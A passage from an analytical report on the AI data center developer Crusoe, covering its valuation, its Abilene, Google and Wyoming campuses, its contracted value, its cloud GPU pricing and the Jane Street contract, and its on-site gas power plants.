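This is probably too low, because the model company was worth about $1 billion and Gornall and Strebulaev assume that larger companies are more likely to list than to be sold. They put the error at 12% for Uber, a much larger company whose newest investors had few special rights. With the same error, Crusoe's shares would be worth about $27.6 billion. A reasonable range for their value is therefore $23 billion to $28 billion, provided that the Series F investors paid a fair price and have no special protection in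 a listing. If they have such protection, the range is too high. When Gornall and Strebulaev gave Uber's newest investors a hypothetical right to block a listing, the error rose to 52%.

### The shares and the whole business

The $30.9 billion is a value for Crusoe's shares. Lenders also have a claim on the business, so its total value, called enterprise value, is the value of the shares plus debt, minus cash.

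If Crusoe received the whole $3.9 billion, subtracting it brings the valuation back to $27.0 billion, before adding any debt or subtracting the cash Crusoe already had. Segal and colleagues list three credit lines with a combined limit of $1.15 billion, and far larger loans for Abilene, a project Crusoe owns jointly with other investors. How much of the Abilene debt to add depends on how much of the project's income one counts as Crusoe's. If a comparison of the valuation with revenue counted all the rent from a building but none of the loans that paid for it, Crusoe would look cheaper than it is.

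## Who rents Crusoe's large data center campuses, and how much has been built?

Crusoe builds its large campuses for a few very big companies. Oracle leases the first, at Abilene, Texas, and Crusoe is building others for Microsoft, Google and customers it has not named. By September 2026 six buildings were ready for use, all at Abilene. By then Crusoe was also advertising a pipeline of more than 40 gigawatts (GW), most of which had no signed customer.

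### Who does what at Abilene

Different companies own and run different layers of the Abilene campus:

| Layer | Company |
|---|---|
| Use of the computers | OpenAI |
| Ownership of the GPUs | Oracle, with chips made by Nvidia |
| Lease of the buildings | Oracle |
| Ownership of the buildings | Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, jointly |
| Design, construction and running of the buildings | Crusoe |
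| Land and grid connection | Lancium |

The three owners formed a $3.4 billion joint venture for the first two buildings in October 2024, according to Built In's *Crusoe Enters $3.4B Joint Venture to Build AI Data Center in Texas* (2024). Lancium, an energy and infrastructure company that prepares sites for data centers, owns the land and arranges the power connection. Crusoe and Lancium plan to divide the work the same way elsewhere in Texas, according to w.media's *Crusoe and Lancium plan to build a new AI data center* (2026).

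Oracle pays its rent to the joint venture, which has to cover its running costs and loan payments before its owners receive anything. As a part owner, Crusoe gets a share of what remains, and it presumably also collects fees for building and operating the site. The rent, the fees and the owners' shares are not public. Sacra expected the campus to bring Crusoe $250 million of revenue in 2026. That is small for a project that cost about $15 billion, but most of the buildings were unfinished when the year began, and the figure may count only Crusoe's part of the rent.

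Oracle probably spends more on the contents of each building than the owners spend on the building itself. The joint venture's $3.4 billion comes to $1.7 billion per building. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, puts the full cost with chips at about $3.9 billion per building. The figures come from different methods, so the gap is only a rough guide to what the computers cost. The walls and roof cost far less. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists the third building at $292 million, which can't include much of the electrical and cooling equipment.

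### Six finished buildings, perhaps eight

Crusoe began clearing land for the first two buildings at the end of May 2024. In March 2025 it started on six more, which would bring the campus to about four million square feet and 1.2 GW. At the time, Data Center Dynamics gave mid-2026 as the completion date.

Epoch AI dates each building from satellite images, state filings and company statements. Some of its dates are firmer than others:

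| Buildings | Ready for use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 26 September 2025 | satellite image, and Crusoe's announcement that the first phase was live |
| 2 | about 24 December 2025 | state filing and satellite images |
| 3 and 4 | by 10 September 2026 | Oracle's earnings call |
| 5 and 6 | by 10 September 2026 | Oracle's earnings call |
| 7 and 8 | about 1 November 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate only |

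Epoch AI estimated that buildings 3 and 4 opened in late May. That was probably too early, because Crusoe (2026) stated on 9 June that two buildings were operational and six were under construction. Epoch AI made its estimate for buildings 7 and 8 in a similar way, by comparing their appearance in March with that of building 3 at a similar stage and adding seven months. Oracle gave no date for these two buildings on its September call, so it is safest to treat six buildings as finished and the last two as likely.

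On that call, Oracle put the capacity of the six buildings at 618 megawatts (MW), or 75% of the campus. That implies 824 MW for all eight, which is lower than the usual figure of 1.2 gigawatts (GW) because it counts only the power that reaches the computers. The 1.2 GW figure also covers cooling, electrical losses and any margin the designers left.

Lochmiller has said that Crusoe finished its first job at Abilene in 11 months, but Epoch AI counts 16 months from the start of land clearing to the full operation of building 1. He may have had an earlier milestone in mind, since Oracle began bringing in racks in June 2025. The later buildings have missed their original deadline of mid-2026 by several months. If all eight buildings were working by November, Crusoe built the campus in 29 months. That pace is impressive even with the delay, since Lochmiller says the fastest competing bidder wanted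 more than 29 months for 100 MW.

Keeping the buildings running has been harder. *Crusoe Pushed Aside at Wyoming AI Project After Google Concerns* (Torrence, Lim and colleagues, Bloomberg, 2026) reports that winter weather early in 2026 disrupted some of the liquid cooling machinery and took buildings offline for days. Only two buildings were operating that winter, so the failure probably stopped most of the working campus. The article's sources were anonymous, and it gives no figures for lost computing time. Such an outage is serious for a tenant with billions of dollars of chips in the building, because the chips lose value even when idle.

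### How Microsoft came to Abilene

Crusoe had room at Abilene for more than eight buildings, and it expected Oracle and OpenAI to take the extra space. Oracle and OpenAI dropped the plan in March 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026), the talks had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta then considered leasing the expansion site, and Nvidia helped arrange its discussions with Crusoe.

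Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's computing infrastructure, wrote that OpenAI had considered expanding at Crusoe's Abilene campus but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". In *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, O'Brien (2026) adds that OpenAI had more than half a dozen other American sites under development, including one with Oracle in Wisconsin.

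Accounts differ on how much of that was Crusoe's fault. Sources told Torrence and colleagues that the reliability problems had strained relations with Oracle, which was reluctant to work with Crusoe beyond the original campus. Oracle replied that Crusoe "remains a strong and reliable partner" and that it regularly looked at new sites with the company. Oracle's praise is weak evidence, because Crusoe was still building six of Oracle's eight buildings at the time and Oracle had little reason to criticize its landlord in public. But the anonymous complaints don't establish that the outages ended the talks, since Bloomberg's earlier article gives financing and OpenAI's needs as the reasons.

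On 27 March, three weeks after news of the cancellation, Crusoe announced that Microsoft would take the expansion. It adds two buildings and a 900 MW gas plant, bringing the planned site to ten buildings and about 2.1 GW. Microsoft had also been part of the first arrangement, in which Oracle was to lease the computers on to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, according to Data Center Dynamics.

Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* estimates that each new building will have 336 MW for its computers, more than three times as much as one of Oracle's buildings. State filings give completion dates in September and November 2027. The schedule has had little outside checking, because nothing was operating there in July 2026 and Epoch AI's latest satellite image was from January, when crews were still clearing the land.

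Crusoe replaced its largest expected tenant within weeks, which suggests that a site with power was easy to fill in the spring of 2026. The change also made Crusoe less dependent on OpenAI's ability to pay.

### Google's campus and the unnamed customers

Crusoe's other known customer is Google, at a campus in Armstrong County, Texas, east of Amarillo. Crusoe applied for local tax relief there in August 2024 with building designs that matched those for Abilene, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects. Construction began in May 2025. Google announced a data center in the county that November, as part of a $40 billion program for Texas, and confirmed to Cleanview that Crusoe was its partner.

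Google will probably own this campus rather than rent it. New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* describes the project as passing into Google's ownership, and in November 2026 Crusoe called itself "the developer of Google's data center campus". If Google does own it, Crusoe would be paid for the site and the building work, and the payments would end when the work did. Crusoe would have less money tied up in the project and less risk from a failing tenant, but it would not get a share of 15 years of rent like the one it has at Abilene.

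Local tax documents describe a 1,030 MW campus in two phases, with 530 MW in four buildings and 500 MW in three more. No building was in operation by late July 2026. A state filing gave September for the first completion, but in *Goodnight*, Epoch AI judged that date too early and estimated mid-December. According to Data Center Map, the local community heard at a September open house that Google would receive the first buildings in early 2027 and that construction would end late that year. The early 2027 date comes from the more recent source and is consistent with Crusoe's record at Abilene.

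In its June statement, Crusoe counted five campuses under contract to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Two were at Abilene, and a third was very probably Google's. The other two were in Texas and Missouri, but Crusoe did not name their customers or exact locations. In July, Crusoe (2026) announced a 1 GW campus with Lancium in Childress, Texas, for "a leading hyperscale technology company". Construction was to begin that summer or in early autumn.

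Childress may be the unidentified Texas campus from the June statement, or it may be a sixth campus. Crusoe's contracted capacity rose from 4.9 GW in June to more than 6 GW in November. Childress accounts for most of that increase if it was a new contract. If Crusoe had already counted it in June, the company must have signed at least another gigawatt elsewhere.

### Pipeline, contracts, construction and operation

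Four measures of Crusoe's size are in circulation, and the largest is more than 30 times the smallest.

| Measure | What it counts | Best current figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | signed projects, sites where Crusoe is negotiating with tenants, and sites in advanced development | over 40 GW (Crusoe, November 2026) |
| Contracted capacity | projects with a signed customer, plus capacity for Crusoe Cloud | over 6 GW (Crusoe, November 2026) |
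| Capacity under construction | sites where builders are at work | at least 1.9 GW (estimate) |
| Capacity in operation | finished buildings that tenants can use | 0.9 GW in September 2026, probably 1.2 GW by November |

Crusoe publishes the first two figures but not a total for capacity under construction. The 1.9 GW estimate combines 0.9 GW for Microsoft and about 1 GW for Google. Childress would raise it to 2.9 GW if work there began on time, and buildings 7 and 8 at Abilene would add 0.3 GW if they are still unfinished. The operating figure counts only Abilene, at 0.15 GW per finished building, and leaves out the smaller sites that serve Crusoe Cloud.

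Abilene's two campuses and Google's make up about 3.1 GW of the June total of 4.9 GW of contracted capacity. The remaining 1.8 GW covers the other Texas campus, the Missouri campus and Crusoe Cloud, and Crusoe has not said how much belongs to each. Campus capacity is contracted when a customer has signed, but contracted cloud capacity could also include space or power that Crusoe itself has reserved and not yet sold to users.

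Capacity measures are easy to mix up. Jean (2026), in *Partner Pulling Out Doesn’t Slow Huge 2.7GW Cheyenne Project Jade Data Center*, described Crusoe's June total as 5 GW of additional capacity for Crusoe Cloud, but most of it was already publicly known campuses for other companies.

Of the four, the pipeline is the least informative about the business. At more than 40 GW, it is about nine times the size of Northern Virginia's entire data center cluster at the end of 2024, and about a quarter of the 156 GW that AI will need by 2030 according to a McKinsey projection Crusoe cites. Its changes over time are also hard to follow. Crusoe put it at more than 20 GW in July 2025. In October 2025, Crusoe (2025) reported a "power pipeline" of over 45 GW, and in June 2026 the company reported a "development pipeline" of over 40 GW. Crusoe may have dropped some projects in between or changed what it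 counts.

Carson Kearl, an analyst at the energy data firm Enverus, told Jean that most of the big projects announced by developers like Crusoe have no publicly disclosed tenant, and he thinks they have none at all. He expects 80% to 85% of the data center projects he tracks to be canceled, mainly because there won't be enough chips to fill them by 2030. If Crusoe's projects were canceled at that rate, 6 to 8 GW of its pipeline would survive, roughly what it has already signed. Crusoe should beat the average, since many of the other developers have never finished a building. But the comparison suggests that little of the $30.9 billion valuation should rest on projects without a customer.

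### A pipeline project in Wyoming

One of those projects ran into trouble publicly. In July 2025 Crusoe and Tallgrass, a pipeline and energy company backed by the investment firm Blackstone, announced a 1.8 GW campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming, with room to grow to 10 GW. Tallgrass would build the power supply and Crusoe the data center. Tallgrass (2025) presented the campus as an addition to Crusoe's planned data center projects. The campus had no announced tenant.

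Crusoe told prospective investors in August 2025, during the fundraising that valued it at $10 billion, that Google was considering a deal in Wyoming similar to the one in Armstrong County, according to a source who spoke to Torrence and colleagues. Crusoe had also sounded out Oracle, which was skeptical of the power plan. County commissioners unanimously approved the Wyoming site plans in January 2026.

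On 9 June 2026 Crusoe said of its Wyoming site, "At the request of our customer, Crusoe has paused its development activities" (quoted in Bass, 2026, *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site*). The next day Black Hills Corp. (2026), the parent company of the local electric utility, contradicted this, stating that the project had not been paused and that Crusoe was "no longer the development partner". On 11 June Torrence and colleagues reported that Crusoe was being pushed out after failing to sign up customers, and that Google had raised concerns about its costs and timetable.

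Both stories are partly true. The phrase "at the request of our customer" had some basis, because a large technology company wanted the site and wanted Crusoe to stop work there. But that company was only a prospective customer. Crusoe's spokesperson conceded to Torrence and colleagues that there was no signed agreement, only exclusive talks. "Paused" was also misleading, because others kept working and Tallgrass told Jean that Crusoe had left about two months earlier.

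Local records support the press account of Crusoe's exit, but the reasons for it are less certain. At a hearing in mid-May, the county's planning director mentioned a meeting with Google, according to the newsletter Measured AI. On 30 June Google filed a site plan naming its own subsidiary as developer and owner, and in July the county told residents that Crusoe had withdrawn. The claim that Google was unhappy with Crusoe's costs and timetable comes only from unnamed people. Another unnamed person, who knew Crusoe's business, said its budget was within the range the customer wanted. Google declined to comment, and neither company has since published a reason.

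The handover was easy because Crusoe controlled little of what made the site valuable. Tallgrass owned the land and was building the power plants. The prospective customer dealt directly with the utility and had already advanced it more than $200 million for generating equipment, refundable under certain conditions. Black Hills' chief executive said in August that negotiating with the final user had been important "from essentially day 1". Crusoe held the local approvals for the data center through a subsidiary and had done some early site work, but it had no lease to keep Google from leaving.

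On November 5, Walter (2026), in *Investing in Wyoming’s infrastructure, energy and workforce*, announced Google's $17 billion investment in its first data center in the state. The next day Crusoe announced that Google had acquired its site, and described the sale as the completion of its "pre-development work". That description understates how much Crusoe's role had shrunk, since in 2025 it had set out to develop the whole campus. Авдеев (2026), in *Google купила у Crusoe площадку Project Jade для ИИ ЦОД*, notes that the price was not disclosed. Tallgrass held the land, so it isn't clear what Google bought, but it was most likely the approvals, the plans and whatever rights to the site Crusoe still had.

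The project has also shrunk, at least for now. Google plans four buildings and 3.08 million square feet, down from five buildings and 4 million square feet in Crusoe's plan. MATR's *Google Commits $17 Billion to Wyoming Data Center Expansion* (2026) gives the project's size as 702 MW, less than half the original 1.8 GW. The utility was still planning for 1.8 GW in August, so 702 MW may be a first stage.

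Wyoming is a single case, and the evidence from it is mixed. Crusoe had picked a site good enough for Google to spend $17 billion on, which supports its judgment about land and power. Crusoe also hadn't counted Wyoming in the 4.9 GW of contracted capacity it reported in June, so it didn't have to cut that figure. But it lost the chance to earn construction fees or many years of rent from the largest project it had announced. The story broke three months before the Series F's initial closing, so investors could have known nearly all of this when they paid 2.45 times the previous share price.

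### The $140 billion of contracted value

Crusoe reports $140 billion of contracted value, the total that its signed contracts are due to pay over their full terms. Contracted value is neither revenue nor profit, so although the total is about four and a half times the company's valuation, that ratio is a poor guide to whether the shares are cheap.

Crusoe can record rent as revenue only once a building opens, and then year by year. If the whole $140 billion came from 15-year leases like Oracle's, it would average $9.3 billion a year once every campus was open. Asplund reports that Crusoe projected revenue of only $998 million for 2025.

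Money due in the future is also worth less than money today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, 15 annual payments of $9.3 billion are worth about $71 billion now, or about $59 billion if they begin two years late. These figures do not subtract costs. Abilene's first eight buildings cost about $12.5 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 6 GW of data centers would cost $75 billion to build before interest on the loans, more than half of the contracted value.

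Crusoe has not published a breakdown of the $140 billion, and several quite different kinds of payment may be in it:

- rent from Oracle and other tenants, either in full or only the part that belongs to Crusoe after its co-owners take theirs
- payments from Google for a campus that Google will own, much of which Crusoe would pass on to builders and equipment suppliers
- charges for electricity, which a landlord often collects from tenants and hands to the supplier
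- contracts with Crusoe Cloud's customers, which pay for chips as well as buildings

Crusoe makes a different profit on a dollar of rent than on a dollar of construction payments. Most of the rent on a finished building is left after running costs, though lenders have first claim on it. A construction payment may leave a margin of a few percent. Because the mix of the two is unknown, nobody outside the company can estimate earnings from the $140 billion.

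The $140 billion total is plausible. Over 6 GW, it works out to about $23 billion per gigawatt, or $1.6 billion a year for 15 years. That would be an annual return of roughly 12% on Abilene's building costs, before expenses, which is believable for a long lease to a strong tenant. But cloud contracts bring in far more per gigawatt than leases, because the customer also pays for the GPUs. If cloud contracts make up a large part of the total, the campuses must account for much less of it than their size suggests.

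## What does Crusoe's cloud business sell, and what did the Jane Street contract add?

Crusoe Cloud rents out GPUs, sells the storage and networking that go with them, and runs AI models for customers who don't want to manage the machines. Crusoe buys the chips for this business itself, so it loses money if they stand idle or become outdated early. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the trading firm Jane Street had agreed to pay Crusoe about $13 billion over five years. That is an average of about $2.6 billion a year, more than two and a half times the revenue Crusoe projected for the whole company in 2025.

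### Renting a GPU

Crusoe's basic cloud product is a rented server, usually with eight GPUs, that the customer controls over the internet. *FAQ* (Mashiana, 2025), a page on Crusoe's support site, lists the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, at $3.90 an hour, or $31.20 for a server of eight. The H200, which has more memory, is $4.29 an hour. Both prices were unchanged on 31 August 2026, according to *6 Best Crusoe Alternatives for AI and GPU Workloads* (Runpod, 2026), a competitor's guide. In October Runpod listed Crusoe's prices for the same two chips as $4.50 and $5.40. Crusoe's own price list includes all four figures, and the higher two are probably for chips on which Crusoe also runs the customer's model.

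Customers can pay for GPUs in three ways:

- On demand, they pay by the hour or second and can stop at any time.
- At spot prices, they pay less, but Crusoe can interrupt the work.
- With a reservation, they commit to a longer term in return for a lower rate.

Crusoe's 2025 price table, *Reserve the latest hardware*, listed the H100 at $2.54 an hour on a three-year reservation, 35% below the on-demand price. Crusoe sells its newest chips mostly through sales staff. Runpod describes this as a drawback for small customers but says it is common for scarce hardware.

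Crusoe charges $0.06 to $0.10 a month per gibibyte of storage (slightly more than a gigabyte). It also sells ordinary processors for preparing data, as well as software that spreads programs over many machines. For training, Crusoe connects GPUs with InfiniBand, a very fast type of network, in clusters of eight to more than 8,000. It charges nothing for moving data in or out, which makes the service cheaper to try and to leave. The three largest American clouds charge for data that leaves.

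### Renting a model

With managed inference, the customer sends text to a model and gets text back, while Crusoe manages the chips and software. The price depends on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An English word averages slightly more than one token.

Crusoe charges $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written for GLM-5.3, one of its larger models. Sending the model a 10,000-token document and getting a 1,000-token answer would cost about 1.8 cents. The same request to GPT-OSS 120B, a cheaper model, would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Crusoe charges less for text that the model has recently processed and can reuse.

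These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and competitors can offer them too. Crusoe therefore has to compete on price, speed and reliability. If its engineers double the number of tokens a GPU produces per hour, each token costs about half as much. Customers can also adapt a model with their own data, or rent GPUs that serve only their model.

Crusoe Cloud's customers have included AI start-ups such as the image company Playground. On 23 September 2026 Crusoe announced a contract worth $65 million a year with Thinking Machines Lab, founded in 2025 by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Most of the work will run on Nvidia's B200 chips at Spark sites, Crusoe's small factory-built data centers, according to 金融界's *Crusoe与Thinking Machines签6500万美元年度算力合同* (2026), a Chinese news report. ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на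 $65 млн* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines will use Crusoe's managed service to run its own Inkling models and two versions of GLM.

### Who loses money when chips age

In its cloud business, Crusoe carries the risk that the chips lose value, whereas Oracle carries that risk at Abilene. Whenever a cloud contract ends, Crusoe also has to find a new customer at the current market price.

The effect on profit is easiest to see for one chip. Suppose that:

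- an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network
- it rents for $2.82 an hour
- power, space and staff cost $5,000 a year, whether or not anyone rents the chip
- at the end of its useful life it is worth nothing

The rental rate is an index value for March 2026 from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that owns shares in Crusoe. It is below Crusoe's list price because large customers usually pay less. The other figures are assumptions. The chip would bring in about $24,700 a year if it were rented every hour. The table shows how much of its lifetime revenue remains after the purchase price and running costs.

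| Share of hours sold | 3-year life | 4-year life | 6-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $11,700 profit | $28,900 profit | $63,400 profit |
| 75% | $600 profit | $14,100 profit | $41,200 profit |
| 60% | $10,500 loss | $700 loss | $18,900 profit |

If Crusoe sells 75% of a chip's hours, the chip barely earns back its price in three years but earns back about twice its price in six. Crusoe borrows to buy chips, and the table leaves out the interest, which would make a short chip life look worse.

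It also assumes a constant rental rate. If the rate fell by 20% a year, the $14,100 profit in the middle of the table would become a loss of about $5,300. Such a fall is plausible because newer chips do more work for the same electricity, which lowers the price of older ones.

In 2026, however, some older chips became more expensive to rent. Crusoe's on-demand price for its top version of the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, rose from $1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.30 in August 2026. The L40S, a smaller chip, went from $1.00 to $1.50. This is good evidence that a GPU can still earn money after six years when chips are scarce, but weaker evidence about chips bought in 2026, which will reach that age in 2032, when chips may be plentiful.

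Rates can also change within weeks. The spot price of a B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour between early March and late April, according to market data cited by Tunguz (2026) in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*. An owner with unrented chips gained from that rise, but prices could fall just as fast.

Useful life also affects reported profit, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it, which is called depreciation. For the chip in the example, with 75% of its hours sold, yearly profit is about $6,900 with a six-year life and about $200 with a three-year life, though the cash coming in is the same. To compare Crusoe's profit with another cloud company's, readers need to know the useful life each company assumes.

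A customer who reserves capacity for three years, paying $2.54 for every hour, brings Crusoe almost exactly as much as selling 90% of the hours at $2.82 would. The reservation protects Crusoe from empty hours and falling rates during those three years, as long as the customer can pay, but Crusoe can't charge more if prices rise.

### The Jane Street contract

On 3 September 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported the five-year contract. Reuters' *Crusoe signs $13 billion AI cloud deal with Jane Street* (2026) repeats the main terms. Crusoe would use its cloud platform to supply clusters of GPUs and other infrastructure for training and inference. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. The Next Web's *Jane Street signs $13bn five-year AI cloud deal with Crusoe* adds that the chips, sites and delivery schedule were undisclosed. The $13 billion figure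 is therefore approximate and comes from unnamed people, though nothing in the coverage contradicts it.

Jane Street trades stocks, bonds and other securities with its own money. It earns much of its income by offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, so it has to be better than its competitors at estimating what a security is worth and how its price is about to move. A small improvement can be worth a lot across billions of dollars of trades. Random movement in market data hides useful patterns, and those patterns fade as other traders find them, so the firm keeps training new models.

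Jane Street said it was "training large, complex models on massive volumes of noisy data", according to The Next Web's *Jane Street commits $6 billion to CoreWeave* (2026). It already owned tens of thousands of high-end GPUs. Renting more lets it expand without finding power and putting up buildings, and a long contract protects it from having to bid for scarce chips later.

Jane Street can probably afford the contract. Its net income in 2024 was $13 billion, as much as the whole Crusoe contract, and its revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 was over $24 billion. It pays for computing out of trading profits, whereas many AI start-ups depend on raising more money from investors. That makes it a comparatively safe customer, although trading profits vary a great deal from year to year and the contract lasts five years.

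CoreWeave, a larger competitor of Crusoe that is listed on the stock market, had made a similar deal with Jane Street in April.

| | CoreWeave | Crusoe |
|---|---|---|
| News of the deal | April 2026, with statements from both companies | September 2026, from unnamed people |
| Computing | about $6 billion | about $13 billion over five years |
| Chips | include Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation | undisclosed |
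| Sites | several data centers | undisclosed |
| Shares bought by Jane Street | $1 billion, at $109 each | none reported |

The share purchase made Jane Street one of CoreWeave's five largest shareholders, so it has a financial interest in CoreWeave's success and a reason to remain a customer. Jane Street has no reported stake in Crusoe. But it committed more than twice as much money to Crusoe five months after signing with CoreWeave, which suggests it wanted a second large supplier and thought Crusoe could deliver. This doesn't show that Crusoe is the better supplier, since CoreWeave may have had no more capacity to offer.

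### When the $13 billion becomes revenue

Divided evenly over five years, the contract is worth $2.6 billion a year, or 40 times the Thinking Machines contract.

At $8.50 an hour, the rate Runpod lists for Crusoe's B200, $2.6 billion would rent about 35,000 chips for a year. At half that rate, which is possible for such a large and long commitment, it would rent about 70,000. One of Nvidia's current racks holds 72 GPUs and uses up to 140 kilowatts, according to Lochmiller, so the computers would need roughly 70 to 140 MW. Oracle's buildings at Abilene each supply about 103 MW to their computers. The contract might fit in one or two such buildings, although a newer generation of chips would change the estimate.

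If Crusoe's $140 billion of contracted value includes Jane Street, it accounts for about 9% of that value but probably only 1% to 2% of the power. Part of the difference has to pay for the tens of thousands of GPUs that Crusoe must buy up front.

As with rent, Crusoe earns revenue only once the service starts. Before then, it has to obtain the chips, install them in a building with enough power and cooling, and test the cluster. If Jane Street pays in advance, accountants treat the payment as a debt until the machines run, because Crusoe still owes Jane Street the computing.

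Suppose half of the machines started work in July 2027 and the other half in January 2028. Crusoe would record about $650 million in revenue in 2027 and the full $2.6 billion in 2028. If both halves were six months late, it would record nothing in 2027 and about $2 billion in 2028. Interest on any money borrowed for the chips would start before the revenue did. A valuation based on $2.6 billion a year therefore depends partly on Crusoe building on schedule, and its later buildings at Abilene ran several months late.

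Once the machines are working, the contract removes most of the risk in the single-chip example. It lasts five years, which is much of a GPU's useful life, and Crusoe wouldn't have to find other customers for those chips during that time. If the chips still have value in the sixth year, Crusoe can rent them out again. But the contract also makes Crusoe heavily dependent on one customer. The known terms don't cover what happens if Jane Street wants to leave early or if the clusters fail as often as the cooling did at Abilene.

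### Its effect on the funding round

Bloomberg's sources said the contract had helped attract interest in Crusoe's fundraising, according to Reuters. Crusoe's best-known contracts were for buildings, and a customer of this size suggested its cloud business could grow beyond start-ups. Crusoe was also seeking a loan secured by its Jane Street contracts before news of the deal came out.

The Jane Street contract seems to have affected the amount raised more than the valuation, since only the amount grew much between July and September. But investors in the talks may have known about the contract well before the press did, in which case the July valuation already reflected it. The people who spoke to Bloomberg may also have had reason to make the round look popular.

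### Hydropower in Paraguay

In October 2026 Crusoe announced its first AI cloud site in Latin America, which it will build in Paraguay with Araico, a local energy and infrastructure developer. The Itaipú dam, on the border with Brazil, will supply the electricity. Telecompaper's *Crusoe to build first AI cloud facility in Paraguay with Araico* reports that the site will serve American customers as well as the region.

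Crusoe will build a 106 MW data center in Paraguay with Araico, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe построит 106-МВт ЦОД в Парагвае совместно с Araico* (2026). InfoNegocios' *Crusoe y Araico preparan un megaproyecto de IA* (2026) reports that the partners plan to open the first phase in mid-2027 and could expand to about 280 MW, but had not said how much they would invest.

*Araico y Crusoe usarán energía de Itaipú para un centro de IA* (Ríos, 2026) reports that Paraguay's state utility will charge $48 per megawatt-hour at first, with yearly increases. A modern GPU and its share of the rack use about two kilowatts, so power would cost roughly ten cents an hour for a chip that rents for several dollars an hour. Even free electricity would barely change that chip's profit. Paraguay's main attraction is probably the large amount of power available soon.

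## Why does Crusoe build its own power plants, equipment and small data centers?

Crusoe argues that electricity, equipment and construction workers are all scarce, so a developer that controls its own supply can finish sooner. It builds gas plants beside its campuses, makes electrical equipment in its own factories, and assembles small data centers, called Spark, that it delivers by truck. Many other developers buy equipment from suppliers and wait for a utility to provide power. The evidence that Crusoe's approach saves time is fairly good for power, although lenient permits in Texas also helped. Spark is much less proven, since its best-documented site started with no more than four units.

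### Queues for power and equipment

Before connecting a very large customer, a utility has to study whether its lines can carry the load, and often has to build new ones. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants completed in 2023 typically took almost five years to go from applying for a grid connection to starting up, compared with less than two years for those completed in 2008. Data centers apply through a different process, but they need the same lines and substations.

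Equipment is slow to arrive too. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity, at about two and a half years in mid-2025. By the end of that year, GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, had sold nearly all the large turbines it could deliver through 2028. A developer that builds a gas plant to avoid waiting for a grid connection may therefore have to wait for turbines.

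Crusoe got around this by ordering early and choosing smaller machines. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* reports that it ordered ten turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024, the month crews began clearing land for the Abilene gas plant. Judging by satellite images, they finished the 360 MW plant 13 months later, in January 2026. Each turbine is an adapted aircraft engine that supplies about 34 MW, whereas one turbine in a large power station may supply several hundred. Crusoe ordered another 19 in June 2025, bringing the total to 29 turbines and nearly 1 GW.

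It is less clear whether the gas plant helped Abilene open sooner. The first two buildings began operating in September and December 2025, before the plant was complete, so the grid probably supplied most of their power. Cleanview thinks the turbines let the campus begin large training runs before the grid can deliver the full gigawatt. If so, the plant helped the later buildings more than it contributed to the first one's record speed.

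Many other developers have decided not to wait for the grid. Developers plan to build gas plants for nearly 60 American data centers, according to Cleanview research cited in The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026). This is good evidence that the wait is real, since running a power plant is a costly distraction for a company that could simply buy electricity. But it also means that on-site gas no longer sets Crusoe apart.

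There is less evidence on labor. Construction in Abilene, a city of about 130,000 people, drew many workers from elsewhere. When one neighbor couldn't sell her house, realtors suggested she rent it to them. A factory lets Crusoe do some of the same work near Denver, where it can hire permanent staff who stay when a project ends.

### Gas, batteries and the grid

Most of the power equipment that Crusoe has announced was not yet running in early December 2026.

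| Source of power | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First gas plant at Abilene | 360 MW | finished in January 2026 |
| Second gas plant at Abilene | 1,330 MW | waiting for a permit |
| Gas plant at Google's campus in Armstrong County, Texas | over 900 MW | planned |
| Wind power for Google's campus | 265 MW | planned |
| Solar panels and used car batteries in Nevada | 12 MW | running since June 2025 |
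| Iron-air batteries | 12 gigawatt-hours | ordered |

Abilene also has a grid connection, and Crusoe says the campus draws mainly on the grid and its large supply of renewable energy. In a story carried by the Tribune, Crusoe said the first plant's ten turbines were only for backup. But their permits allow continuous use, and Cleanview suggests they may be the main supply for some training work until the grid connection reaches full capacity. *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* (Simon, 2026) includes a thermal image from late March that shows one of the turbines running. The image is consistent with either account, because backup turbines need regular test runs.

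The second plant is probably the one that will supply Microsoft. In March, Crusoe (2026) announced an on-site power plant for Microsoft's campus, and TechSpot gives its capacity as 900 MW. The permit application for the second plant covers more. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station*, which uses the campus's official name, lists 1,398 MW of new gas turbines with a planned start in 2027, the year Microsoft's buildings are due. Deceleration's *Abilene Longhorn Data Center Public Hearing Called for Dec. 21* (2026) gives a newer figure of 1,330 MW. At 34.1 MW each, these totals correspond to 41 and 39 turbines, so Crusoe may have dropped two during the review. The capacity above 900 MW could be spare turbines for repairs and breakdowns. The link to Microsoft is still uncertain because Crusoe applied for the permit in 2025, when it expected Oracle and OpenAI to take the space.

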